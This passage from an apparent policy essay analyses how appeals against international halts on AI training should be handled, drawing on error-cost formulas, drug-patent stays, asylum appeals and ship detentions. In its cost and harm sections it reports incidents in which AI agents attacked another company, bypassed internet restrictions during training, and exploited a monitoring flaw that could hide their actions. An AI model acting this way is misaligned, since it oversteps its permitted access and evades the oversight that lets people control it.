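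The formula treats every reversal as proof that the system was safe. But a reviewing body might reverse a halt because the halting body skipped a hearing, without deciding whether the danger was real. The EU's judges reversed Kadi's asset freeze in this way. Suppose half of the 30% chance of reversal came from procedural faults, and the trigger finding was sound in all those cases. The chance that the system is dangerous would then rise from 70% to 85%, and the break-even q for the trillion-dollar harm would fall from 0.1% to 0.08%. The correction is small here but would be large for a halt with a sound trigger finding and a badly flawed procedure.

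### The cost of pausing a run

Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, because hardware failures interrupt long runs. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a developer loses during a stop besides the use of its chips.

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller-scale training continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The earlier post had called the run "planned", so it is unclear how much training OpenAI had done before the hold. The episode is therefore better evidence that a developer can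 delay a run than that it can resume one halfway through.

OpenAI said that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Engineers had to isolate training systems from the internet and move each type of work to a safer environment. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. This expense and delay came mostly from the safeguards, not from the pause itself. A developer under an international halt might also face them if the halting body required similar safeguards before lifting it.

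OpenAI paused again in September after a separate incident. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the rates in the example, eleven days of idle chips would cost about $53 million.

These pauses cost less than a halt would, because OpenAI chose what to stop, decided for itself when the conditions for restarting were met, and kept some of its chips working. A developer under a narrow halt might also keep some chips working, in which case the $288 million overstates its loss. If the halt covered every large run, the developer would have less use for its chips.

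### Lost lead and the pace of progress

Lead time is harder to get back than computing time, especially when AI is improving quickly. OpenAI first treated one of its models as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February 2026. About seven months later, by 1 September, it had placed Astra at "Critical", the level at which a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without human guidance.

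Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 are another sign of how fast AI is advancing. In this test, AI agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out what the goal is. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up, which is the result to compare with earlier models.

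AI may also be speeding up the research itself. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, only modestly. By mid-August, the typical researcher used them daily and consumed more than $600 of computing a day.

These figures suggest that two months matter. A 60-day halt would last more than a quarter of the time between OpenAI's two risk levels and use up a similar share of the seven-month American lead in Finke's paper. But none of the figures measures the value of lost time. OpenAI defines its own risk levels and decides when a model has reached them, and a rising test score does not necessarily bring in more customers.

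Fast progress also makes saved weights less valuable the longer a halt lasts. A developer halted for 60 days could resume from its checkpoint and still finish a competitive model. After a year, competitors might have released something better, and finishing the old run might not be worth the electricity. The developer would then lose the money it spent on the first half of the run as well as the time. So the cost of a halt may rise faster than its length, and the $13.9 billion estimate for a year could be too low.

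Fast progress can also weaken the developer's case. If models gain dangerous abilities quickly, the second half of a training run could add more danger than the first, which would raise q and perhaps H.

### Gains that nobody can take back

Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that Posner's formula counts the irreversible losses from a wrong ruling but ignores the irreversible gains. In his example, a company with a patent on a chemical process that might lead to a medical treatment asks a court to stop a rival from researching a similar process. If the court wrongly refuses, the patent holder suffers a loss and the rival keeps results it had no right to obtain. If the court wrongly stops the research, the rival loses time and the patent holder gains an undeserved advantage.

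Lichtman adds these gains to the formula. For a training halt, let G be what the developer gains by finishing a run that should have stayed halted, and R what its competitors gain from a wrongful halt. The halt should then stay in force if

(1 − p) × (q × H + G) > p × (C + R)

Suppose that in the example G and R are both $2 billion and the chance of reversal is still 30%. Even if resumed training carried no danger, the left side would be $1.4 billion and the right side $1.29 billion, so the halt would stay in force simply because it was probably lawful.

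Lichtman might not mind this, since he wants courts to focus on which side is likely to win, but it is an odd basis for a safety measure. He argues that his approach doesn't count the same wrong twice, because undeserved gains separately affect how companies behave. That is convincing for patents, which exist to distribute the rewards of research, but less convincing for a halt, which exists to prevent harm. Much of R is also the same market share already counted in C as the developer's loss.

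He is right that a developer that loses its appeal still keeps what it learned from finishing the run, and this counts on the other side of the formula. G could decide the case if the danger is modest, but it makes little difference if the expected harm is large. With a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar harm, for instance, q × H is $50 billion.

### Harm during training and afterwards

Resumed training can cause harm before the model is finished. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run because the agent being trained had bypassed the company's internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run did not stop automatically as expected, so staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

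The company said it had contained the incident, so the incident shows that a model can act outside its limits during training, but not that it would do billions of dollars of damage. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

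A promise to keep the finished model in a sealed data centre until the ruling would therefore not remove the whole danger. A halt would not remove it all either, because someone could still steal the half-trained model. OpenAI has added encryption for Astra's checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The formula should subtract from q the danger that remains under a halt. If a thief could already do most of the damage with the checkpoint, stopping the run would achieve little, and the halting body should first make sure the developer stores the checkpoint securely.

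### The value of waiting for evidence

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that waits can still build later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, keeping both choices open has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. This value exists even if the government is not averse to risk.

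In another invented example, finishing a training run would be worth $8 billion, but there is a 1% chance that the system is dangerous and would cause $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so finishing now has an expected value of $3 billion and looks worthwhile.

Now suppose that a 60-day review would reveal for certain whether the system was dangerous. Waiting costs $2.29 billion, as before. There is a 99% chance that the developer can then finish safely, and a 1% chance that it cancels the run and avoids the harm. The expected value of waiting is 99% of $8 billion minus $2.29 billion, or about $5.6 billion. That is $2.6 billion more than the expected value of finishing at once, even though finishing at once is better than never finishing.

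The advantage of waiting depends on how reliably the review detects danger. If it detected only half of dangerous systems, waiting would be worth about $3.2 billion, barely more than finishing at once. If it detected fewer than about 47% of them, waiting would not be worth its cost. A reviewing body that checks only the halting body's procedure would learn almost nothing about the danger, so option value would be a weak reason for keeping the halt in force unless somebody else was testing the saved model in the meantime.

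The term (1 − p) × q × H in the error-cost formula already represents harm that could occur before the ruling and that a halt would prevent, so drafters should not add option value as a separate item. Option value is instead a reason to use the waiting time well, by giving testers access to the checkpoint from the first day.

Lichtman describes a similar conflict between accuracy and effectiveness. Judges who wait for all the evidence decide more accurately, but by then events may have fixed part of the outcome. A short halt with testing eases this conflict because the developer can still finish the run and the judges can still stop it. A long halt eases it less, because resuming may no longer be a real option for a developer that has fallen far behind.

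### When the possible harm is enormous

If H is large enough, the formula always keeps the halt in force. MIRI fears human extinction, and any price put on that would be far above $1 trillion. At $1 quadrillion, which is several years of world economic output, the break-even q in the original example would be about one in a million. Even if the halt had a 99% chance of reversal, a q of about 1 in 4,400 would keep it in force. A halting body could then win every dispute over interim relief by describing a bad enough disaster.

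Governments that want to keep training could use the same method. They might claim that losing the lead would leave them open to attack by a rival with a better model, or that delaying medical discoveries would cause deaths. Because the formula counts harm to third parties on both sides, C could become as enormous as H, and the result would depend on which side could imagine worse harm.

Courts usually require evidence of the claimed harm. American Hospital Supply claimed that the sudden end of the contract had damaged its reputation with its dealers. Posner gave this little weight because it was speculative, and relied on the unsold stock and the manufacturer's insolvency. In Pfizer's case, the EU judges held that authorities cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. A body that halts training would similarly have to show how the system could cause the harm and which test results suggest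 that it can.

One way to apply this is to calculate each kind of harm separately, so that evidence for a small harm cannot support a claim about a large one. Suppose tests suggest a 2% chance that the system causes a cyberattack with $10 billion in damage during the appeal, which adds $200 million to the expected harm. The halting body also fears a trillion-dollar disaster, and its evidence supports a 0.05% chance of one, which adds $500 million. The total of $700 million is below the $980 million needed to keep the halt in force. If the chance of the disaster were 0.1%, the total would be $1.2 billion and the halt should stay in force.

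No test could distinguish a q of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. Statisticians need about 3,000 trials without a single failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That result would hold only for the conditions they tested, whereas q also depends on theft, staff mistakes and whatever the model learns next. For the largest harms, the outcome therefore depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. A developer that had to prove that q was below 0.1% would almost never succeed, and a halting body that had to prove it was above 0.1% would often fail even when the danger was real.

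A workable middle course would require the halting body to show a credible way the harm could occur, supported by tests on the actual system, but not to prove an exact probability. The developer could then challenge that explanation or the tests. This would rule out halts based on speculation alone but would rightly still allow halts based on strong evidence of a terrible danger.

A time limit addresses another part of the objection, because if the halt needs a fresh justification every 60 days, its harm cannot keep growing without anyone checking the evidence again. The developer should also be able to ask for an earlier review if it has new facts. In the stapler case, Posner noted that Hospital Products could have asked the trial judge to lift the order after its finances changed, and he doubted its complaints partly because it never had. A halting body with a frightening enough estimate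 could still renew the halt each time, so it should have to report what its tests have found since the last renewal.

### Governments that disagree about the numbers

Judges have trouble putting numbers into the formula even in a dispute over staplers. Luther Swygert, who dissented in the 1986 case, pointed out that the majority had not assigned a number to any of its variables. Posner had conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the variables, and said that the formula was only meant to help judges think.

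Mullenix is harsher, arguing that the formula makes a judge's personal estimates look objective. Her examples of trial judges using it include *Nagy*, a 1986 Wisconsin case in which the judge thought the harms on the two sides were roughly equal and the plaintiffs' chances "rather low". He refused the injunction because of his impression of who would win, and might have done the same without the formula. Cogdill argues in *The Law of Vibes* (2024) that the test for preliminary injunctions should try to reduce the influence of judges' biases. That would be important on an international panel whose members came from competing states.

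Governments would disagree far more than judges do. Suppose two governments apply the formula correctly and accept the same value for C. The halted developer's government thinks that the appeal has a 60% chance of success and that training has a 0.5% chance of causing $20 billion in harm, so it calculates that the expected cost of a wrongful halt is about 34 times that of a wrongful resumption. A rival government thinks that the appeal has a 10% chance of success and that training has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so it calculates that the expected cost of a wrongful resumption is almost 200 times that of a wrongful halt.

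Averaging the two estimates would not solve this. The first government puts the expected harm at $100 million and the second at $50 billion, so the average is about $25 billion and the halt stays in force. Because the average is about half the higher estimate, the more alarmed government has a reason to exaggerate. The halted government could likewise inflate C by exaggerating its losses.

The treaty could instead divide the work. Judges are best placed to estimate p, because it depends on the strength of the legal arguments. Independent technical staff could estimate q from the tests. The states could agree on H in advance for broad kinds of danger, such as a major cyberattack or a system that escapes human control. They would argue about those values too, but before anyone knew whose run the halting body would stop first. A government that might be either the halted party or a neighbour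 that fears the run has some reason to choose a value it could accept in both positions. This works less well if only two states have developers large enough to face a halt, because the other states would never be the halted party.

The formula can also be turned into a rule about how strong an appeal must be. The halt should be suspended only if the chance of reversal is higher than

(q × H) ÷ (q × H + C)

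The table uses the cost of the 60-day halt, about $2.29 billion.

| Expected harm from resuming if the finding is sound (q × H) | Suspend the halt only if the chance of reversal is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30% |
| $10 billion | 81% |
| $50 billion | 96% |

A treaty could use words instead of these percentages. It could let the reviewing body suspend a halt imposed because of a modest danger if the appeal raises serious doubts, but suspend one imposed because of a grave danger only if the appeal is very likely to succeed. Judges already work with phrases like these. They would still disagree about how to classify particular cases, but they would not have to decide whether the chance of disaster is 0.05% or 0.1%.

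## Appeals filed to gain time

The error-cost formula treats the chance of reversal as fixed, but the rule on suspension affects which appeals governments file. If filing an appeal suspends the halt, a government can gain from an appeal it expects to lose. If the halt stays in force, the halted side wants a quick ruling, while its competitors benefit from delay.

### What delay is worth

Under automatic suspension, a government gains from appealing if

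g × d + p × W > K

Here g is the value of a day of training to the halted side, d is the number of training days the suspension allows, and K is the cost of the appeal. The chance of winning is p, and W is the extra value of a win. In a hopeless appeal p is zero, but the appeal is still worth filing whenever g × d exceeds K.

In the earlier cost example, a 60-day halt cost the developer $2.29 billion, or about $38 million a day. If an appeal costs $20 million in lawyers and experts, again an invented figure, it would pay for itself by avoiding a little over half a day of the halt. In the opening example, a suspension would let the developer complete its last 65 days of training ten months before the judgment. Those days would be worth about $2.5 billion, more than 120 times the cost of the appeal, and the developer could also use the finished model until the ruling.

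Filing a hopeless appeal might harm the government's diplomatic standing, because it would find it harder to complain when another state did the same. But it might still file, since the developer could offer to cover the legal costs and the government might want the model for itself.

If the halt stays in force, g × d drops out of the formula, and an appeal pays only if p × W is greater than K. If a win were worth $2 billion, the government would need more than a 1% chance of success, so a weak appeal would still be worth filing unless it was hopeless.

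Other parties would then gain from delay. If competitors gained $2 billion from a 60-day halt, as in the earlier example, each extra day of review would be worth about $33 million to them. Their governments could ask to join the case and then request more time to study the evidence. The halting body earns nothing from delay, but a slow review postpones any ruling that it was wrong. It also controls most of the evidence, so it could hold up the case by releasing test results late or announcing further tests. A treaty that keeps the halt in force therefore needs deadlines for the halting body and other states as well as the government that appeals.

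Qatar's neighbours gained two years from an appeal that the ICJ rejected on every ground, and governments still appeal to a WTO body that has no members. These cases show that delay can be valuable, but not how often parties go to court to get it. There are better figures on how often this happens in disputes over American drug patents.

### The 30-month stay in American drug law

The Hatch-Waxman Amendments of 1984 let a company apply to sell a generic copy of a drug before the brand-name company's patents expire. The generic company must notify the brand-name company that it considers the patents invalid or not infringed. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the Food and Drug Administration cannot approve the copy for 30 months after the notice, unless the patents expire or a court rules for the generic company sooner. This delay takes effect even if no judge has considered whether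 the lawsuit has any merit.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, demanded documents from drug companies to find out whether they were exploiting this rule. The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) covers 104 drug products for which generic companies filed such challenges between 1992 and 2000. The FTC (2002) told Congress that brand-name companies sued the first challenger over 72% of the products, and that generic companies won 73% of the cases that courts had decided.

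Brand-name companies therefore lost most of the decided cases, although each lawsuit could block a competitor. This does not prove they sued only to gain time, because generic companies choose which patents to challenge and probably choose weak ones. The figure also leaves out settled cases.

A single 30-month stay usually did little harm, because the FDA took about 25 and a half months on average to approve a generic application even when nobody sued. District courts took about as long to decide the lawsuits.

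The bigger problem was repeated stays. After a generic company had applied for approval, the brand-name company could add another patent to the FDA's official list, the Orange Book. The generic company then had to respond to that patent too, and a new lawsuit could start another 30-month stay. The FTC found eight drugs with extra stays, which delayed approval by 4 to 40 months beyond the first stay. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of these drugs, and each time found the patent invalid or not infringed.

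Four rulings are a small sample, but it matters that nobody had screened the patents beforehand. The FDA said it lacked the expertise and resources to check whether a patent belonged on the list, and courts had held that generic companies could not sue to challenge a listing. Lawsuits were also becoming more complicated. In lawsuits over best-selling drugs, brand-name companies relied on three patents in one of nine cases before 1998, and on three or more in five of eight from 1998 onward. Cases with several patents tended to take longer, so a treaty might also need to limit how many grounds a government can raise in an urgent appeal.

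In 2003 Congress largely adopted the FTC's recommendation and limited brand-name companies to one automatic stay per generic application. A company with a later patent can still sue and ask for a preliminary injunction, but it has to persuade a judge to grant one.

Later research suggests that companies still have strong reasons to seek delay, although it does not measure the stays themselves. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (2025) looks at four drugs that faced no generic competition for 7 to 13 months after their key protection expired. Their US sales in the year before generics arrived ranged from $307 million to $3.1 billion. *Modification patents across multiple NDAs in pharmaceutical protections* (2026) reports that patents on later modifications added a median of 2.3 years of protection across 199 drugs. The reform stopped later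 patents from triggering repeated stays, but companies can still benefit from obtaining them. Which patents companies may list in the Orange Book also remains contested. According to *Tertiary Patents on Drugs Approved by the FDA* (2026), courts and the FTC now consider whether a patent's claims mention the drug's active ingredient when deciding whether a company may list it.

Some brand-name drug companies have also paid for delay by compensating generic companies in settlements. These settlements kept generics off the market about 17 months longer on average than settlements without compensation. Under a halt treaty, a rival state could offer the halted government money or trade concessions to drop a good appeal. In 2002 the FTC recommended that drug companies send it copies of certain agreements, and a treaty could likewise require states to disclose any deal to end an appeal.

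One company's settlement could also delay other companies. The first generic company to challenge a patent can get 180 days without competition from other generics, and the FDA cannot approve the others until that period ends. Of the 20 final settlements in the FTC's study, 14 had the potential to delay the start of the 180 days. A halt on a whole class of AI systems would create a similar risk if the treaty allowed only one appeal at a time, because the first state to file could stall while the others waited. Any affected state should therefore be able to take over a stalled appeal.

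The 30-month stay under the drug rule has an effect similar to a halt on training because it keeps a product off the market. A halting body that issued a new halt whenever a ruling approached would be acting much like a company that kept adding patents. Under automatic suspension, the halted government could use the same tactic by filing a new appeal every time the halting body amended its order.

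### The right to stay during an asylum appeal

Suspending a deportation protects people who face torture, but it also gives people with no valid claim more time in the country. EU lawmakers have tried to separate the two groups. The European Union's Dublin III Regulation of 2013, which it has since replaced, determined which member state had to examine an asylum application. If a person appealed against a transfer to another member state, Article 27(3) let each country choose one of three rules:

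- The person could stay until the court had decided the appeal.
- The appeal automatically suspended the transfer, but the suspension lapsed after a reasonable period, during which a court had to decide whether to extend it.
- The person could ask a court to suspend the transfer, and the authorities had to wait until the court had ruled on the first request.

Under each rule, the authorities had to wait at least until a judge had considered whether to suspend the transfer. A mistaken transfer was also easier to reverse than a deportation to a dangerous country, because the state that made the transfer had to take the person back and pay for the journey.

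Under the first rule, the developer in the four-month run could finish training. Under the other two, it could train until the judge ruled on suspension, completing about 11% of the remaining training every week. Dublin III did not define a "reasonable" period, but an AI treaty would have to state the period in days.

The authorities could also gain from delay. A country normally had six months to carry out a transfer, and if it missed the deadline it became responsible for the application. If an appeal suspended the transfer, the six months ran from the final decision on the appeal, so the applicant could not make the country miss the deadline by appealing. But authorities that had lost in the first court sometimes appealed and asked the higher court to suspend the deadline.

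Migration Law Clinic's *Who can stop the clock* (2021) argues that the regulation did not allow this, although Article 27 did not explicitly forbid it. In 2023 the Court of Justice allowed such orders only if the transfer had already been on hold during the first appeal. A treaty with a deadline for confirming or reviewing a halt would likewise have to specify who can pause the deadline, and when.

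For asylum applications made from 12 June 2026, the EU has narrowed the right to stay during an appeal. Under Article 68 of its Asylum Procedures Regulation, a rejected applicant can still normally remain until the first court rules, but the exceptions are wide. They include most border cases, many repeat applications and cases in the accelerated procedure. That procedure now covers applicants from countries whose nationals succeed in at most 20% of cases, unless conditions there have changed significantly or the applicant belongs to a group with different needs.

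An applicant in one of these groups has to ask a judge for permission to stay. The applicant gets at least five days to ask, and the authorities must normally wait for the judge's answer before removing the applicant. Further appeals bring no automatic right to stay, though a court can still allow it. For repeat applications, a country may choose not to wait for the judge's answer if it considers that the applicant appealed "merely in order to delay or frustrate" removal.

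The new EU asylum laws require countries to set an appeal deadline of five to ten days in many asylum cases. Peers (2024), in *The new EU asylum laws, part 7*, thinks the shortest deadlines may breach the right to an effective remedy. EU judges have rejected a three-day deadline in an accelerated case and an eight-day deadline for inadmissible applications, but accepted ten days in another case. Peers also questions how a country can respect the ban on sending people into danger if it removes them before a judge has decided whether they may stay.

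Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) criticizes the new laws more broadly for making it easier for governments to rush decisions and limit safeguards. The European Parliament's *Application of the ‘safe third country’ concept* (2026) describes a further step in this direction, an amendment adopted in February that gives countries more flexibility to reject applications without examining their merits.

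An AI treaty could not easily copy the EU's method of grouping cases by their usual success rate, because that method relies on large numbers of past asylum decisions and nobody has ever appealed against an international training halt. The treaty could instead distinguish appeals by the appealing state's conduct. For example, it could deny a stay to a state that had refused to admit inspectors or was appealing a second time against the same trigger finding without new evidence. A reviewing body could check those facts quickly. Deciding whether a government had appealed "merely" to delay would be much harder, because governments with weak but honest cases also want time.

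Short deadlines for filing would do little to prevent delay, since most of the time passes after filing. The new asylum regulation requires countries to set reasonable time limits for their courts that leave room for a complete examination. Peers notes that under the earlier law, EU judges told national courts to ignore a time limit if they needed longer to consider an appeal properly. The same could happen with a sixty-day limit on reviewing a trigger finding.

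### Remedies for delay

A limit of one stay per case worked reasonably well in drug law because the first stay mostly overlapped with the FDA's review. The developer in the opening example needs only one long suspension to finish training, so the limit would help only if the suspension were short. It could then prevent a government from renewing a thirty-day suspension by filing another appeal. The treaty would have to count suspensions per training run, not per order or per state. It should also treat any training that continues from the same saved weights as the same run. Otherwise, the developer could continue under a new name and get another suspension.

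Requiring permission to appeal would let a judge reject hopeless cases early. But if filing suspended the halt while the judge considered permission, the developer could complete a tenth of its remaining training even if the decision took only a week. The treaty could avoid this by suspending the halt only once the judge had granted permission. Weak appeals with an arguable point would still get through. Brand-name companies lost 73% of the decided patent cases in the FTC's study, but many of their lawsuits would probably have been arguable enough to get permission.

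If the halt stays in force during an appeal, developers already have little reason to file hopeless appeals, and requiring permission to appeal could do more harm than good. A developer might be unable to show that its appeal has a real chance before it has seen the halting body's test results. Requiring permission makes more sense for a second appeal, because by then both sides have had access to the evidence and one panel has ruled.

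Under automatic suspension, making a state pay the other side's legal costs after a hopeless appeal would do little to deter such appeals. To deter the appeal in the example, the penalty would have to exceed the roughly $2.5 billion gained from 65 days of training. If judges recognised only half of hopeless appeals, it would have to be about $5 billion. Few governments would accept such penalties, and those that did might be afraid to bring good appeals. Dublin III let countries refuse free legal help for appeals with "no tangible prospect of success", but that affects only people who cannot afford a lawyer and would not deter a government acting for one of the world's richest companies.

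Ordinary costs orders would be more useful if the halt stayed in force, because a hopeless appeal would then gain the halted government little or nothing. The reviewing body could also use them against a rival state that repeatedly asked for more time, but at $33 million a day the rival might still think the delay worth paying for. The judges could instead refuse the extension and decide on the evidence they had.

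Public scrutiny may also help. The FTC challenged interim agreements over three drugs, alleging that brand-name companies had paid generic companies to stay off the market. It found no new agreements of that kind between April 1999, shortly after its investigations became public, and the end of the study period, though the decline might have had other causes.

With a lapse date, the halt would end unless the reviewing body confirmed it by a set date, such as the sixtieth day. This would put pressure on the halting body, because it could no longer win with a weak case just by letting the appeal drag on.

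But a lapse date, like the automatic expiry of American emergency railway orders, lets the halted side gain by delaying the review. The halted government could challenge the judges, withhold access to the model or submit thousands of pages the week before the deadline. If it delayed confirmation beyond the sixtieth day, the developer would restart and finish about 125 days after the halt, roughly eight months before the year-long appeal ended. A lapse under the second option in Dublin III has the opposite effect, because the suspension ends and the authorities may carry out the transfer.

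To deal with obstruction, Dublin III allowed the six-month deadline for a transfer to be extended to eighteen months if the applicant absconded. A treaty could similarly add a day to the confirmation period for each day of delay that the reviewing body attributed to the halted state. That would not help if the judges were slow. In that case, a missed deadline could have a smaller consequence than ending the halt, such as transferring the appeal to substitute judges or making the halting body prove its case again.

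### When the authority does not answer

A treaty also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. The table compares four such rules, including one in the version of the MIRI treaty draft on the book's website.

| Request or notice | What happens if nobody responds in time | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: petition against a shutdown order, 5 days | The petition counts as refused | The government |
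| MIRI draft, website version: report of a planned training run, 30 days | The run counts as approved | The developer |
| Dublin III: request to take back an asylum applicant, one month or two weeks | The requested country counts as having agreed | The country that asked |
| Hatch-Waxman: notice of a patent challenge, 45 days | No automatic stay begins | The generic company |

Under the last three rules, a party that fails to respond loses something. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, the Secretary of Homeland Security's silence counts as a refusal, so he gets the result he probably wants by doing nothing. The bill, which is in the U.S. Congress, does not require reasons for a refusal, so a silent refusal comes without any. Under its third option, Dublin III did require a court to give reasons for refusing to suspend a transfer. The Act's rule does prevent the Secretary from keeping a petition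 pending indefinitely. But the company's sixty days for going to court run from the order, so it gets no extra time to challenge a silent refusal.

The MIRI rule protects a developer that needs approval for a mid-sized run from an agency that ignores its report. But the agency can easily avoid approving the run by silence, because it can extend the thirty-day period by giving notice that it needs more time. The draft sets no limit on extensions, so the rule favours the agency once it has given notice. A state can appeal to the agency's director or the Executive Council if the delay becomes excessive.

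Allowing extensions makes sense because, without them, a state could report hundreds of training runs in the same week and hope that the agency overlooked a dangerous one. A limit of, say, one thirty-day extension per run would protect honest developers but would not solve this problem. The limit could apply only to runs that the agency had time to examine, or the agency could require states to spread out their reports.

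The draft has no similar rule for a run the agency has already halted, so training stays stopped if the agency doesn't respond. A developer could try to get around this by abandoning the run and reporting a slightly different one. If the agency then failed to answer or extend the deadline, the new run would count as approved after thirty days, even if it started from the halted model's saved weights. The drafters could prevent this by requiring express approval for any run that uses those weights or closely repeats the halted run.

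Treating silence as approval of a request to suspend or lift a halt would be too dangerous, because one missed deadline could let the developer finish training. The Kill Switch Act's rule would be safer if unanswered requests went automatically to independent judges. The halting body would then have a fixed time, perhaps two days, to explain why the halt should continue. If it gave no explanation, the judges could count that against it when deciding whether to grant a stay.

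## Compensation and security for losses during an appeal

A treaty could keep the halt in force during the appeal and require compensation for the developer if the halt turns out to be wrong. EU law on unsafe ships already works this way. Under Directive 2009/16/EC, inspectors in EU ports can detain a foreign ship that they consider dangerous, and the ship stays in port while the owner appeals. If the owner proves that the detention was undue, it is entitled to compensation for its losses, which is more than a WTO member gets for past losses.

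### Compensation for detained ships

When EU lawmakers amended the directive in 2024, they kept both the rule that an appeal does not suspend a detention and the right to compensation. The text published by the Council of the EU rewrites the paragraph on the right of appeal but repeats the rule. In the article that contains the right to compensation, it changes only a paragraph about voyage data recorders. Member states have until July 2027 to put the amendments into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024).

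The burden of proof can be very heavy. *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2011* implemented the directive in Britain while it was an EU member. To be paid by the government, the owner must prove to an arbitrator both that the inspector's opinion had no valid basis and that there were no reasonable grounds for the detention. A developer under the same rule would get no compensation if the halting body had reasonably relied on a test that later proved misleading, and most honest mistakes about a half-trained model would probably be of that kind.

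The *Lantau Peak*, a Malaysian-owned ship, arrived in Vancouver in April 1997 with corroded hull frames. Canadian inspectors detained it, although the Japanese society that certified it considered it seaworthy. The owner asked for an administrative review, which took 85 days and relaxed the repair standard. The ship left in August. According to *Canada v. Berhad* (2005), a summary of the litigation, the trial judge found that the inspectors had been negligent and officials had unduly delayed the review. He awarded the owner almost C$6 million, including interest.

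The Federal Court of Appeal overturned the award in 2005, holding that the inspectors' decisions were reasonable and that judging the risk "belonged to them, not to the court". The Supreme Court of Canada (2006) refused to hear a further appeal. The owner had won an easier repair standard in 1997 but had still received nothing nine years later. Courts would have at least as much reason to defer to a halting body's technical staff.

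Nobody appears to publish how many shipowners claim compensation or how many receive it. European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections. Successful claims seem to be rare. *The Van Gogh*, a dispute over a cruise ship, was apparently the first case in a century about whether a detention under British merchant shipping law was legal, according to *Invalid Detention*, a note in a maritime law journal.

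If the owner does not use the national appeal procedure, the state where the ship is registered can ask a panel of officials from four other countries to review the detention. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2018* reports 566 detentions and seven requests for review that year. The panel took four of the cases and found one detention unjustified. Four cases are far too few to estimate how often inspectors are wrong. Most owners presumably repair the ship and leave, because a few days' delay costs less than a lawsuit.

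The panel gives its opinion within 30 days, but Paris MoU's *Detention review panel procedure* says the opinion does not bind the country that detained the ship. Owners may not even use the findings of a similar Asia-Pacific panel as grounds for a compensation claim, according to MarineLink's *Tokyo MOU to Establish Detention Review Panel*. An AI treaty would need the opposite rule, under which a ruling that the halt was wrong also settles whether the developer has a claim, so that the developer does not have to prove the same point twice.

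### The *Norstar*

The *Norstar* was a Panamanian-flagged tanker that sold fuel to yachts in the Mediterranean. In September 1998 Spanish authorities seized it off Mallorca at the request of Italy, which suspected smuggling and tax evasion. An Italian court ordered its release in March 2003, but by then the ship was no longer seaworthy and the owner never collected it. Panama took Italy to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in December 2015. In April 2019 the tribunal found by 15 votes to 7 that Italy had violated the freedom of navigation (ITLOS, *The M/V "Norstar" Case (Panama v. Italy)*, 2019).

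Panama had claimed about $27 million plus almost $25 million in interest. The judges awarded $285,000, or about $494,000 with interest. IISTL's *The Norstar case at the International Tribunal* (2019) puts the award at less than 1% of the claim.

The full judgment, ITLOS's *M/V "Norstar"* (2019), explains why so little survived:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ship, $625,000 | $285,000 | The judges preferred the estimate of Italy's expert |
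| Owner's lost profits | Nothing | Panama produced no accounts or invoices |
| Crew wages after the seizure | Nothing | The owner owed them under its contracts anyway |
| Cargo of fuel | Nothing | Panama did not prove that it was on board |

Delay made the evidence worse. Italy's expert had never inspected the ship, and Panama's estimate dated from 2001, more than two years after the seizure. Panama caused much of the delay by waiting seventeen years to file, but the case then took more than three years. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by having independent accountants record the developer's costs from the first day of a halt, before anyone knows who will win.

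Under the tribunal's reasoning on wages, a halt does not cause a developer's salary costs or the rent on any long-term chip lease, because the developer would owe them whether or not it was training. The developer would instead have to claim the value of the work that its staff and chips could have done, which is harder to prove than a bill. Drafters who want the treaty to cover idle chips and staff therefore have to write that into it.

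In 1999, Italy had offered to release the ship in return for a bond of 250 million lire, which by Italy's account was less than a quarter of the value Panama claimed. The tribunal held that this conditional offer did not end the wrong. But it said judges could consider an owner's refusal to post a bond when assessing the loss, and it excluded all damage after the owner learned of the unconditional release. If an AI treaty followed this approach, a developer could refuse unreasonable conditions for resuming without losing its whole claim. It would have to restart promptly once the halting body lifted the halt, and it could not claim losses it could have avoided, for example by using the chips for permitted work.

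### Promises to pay for a wrong injunction

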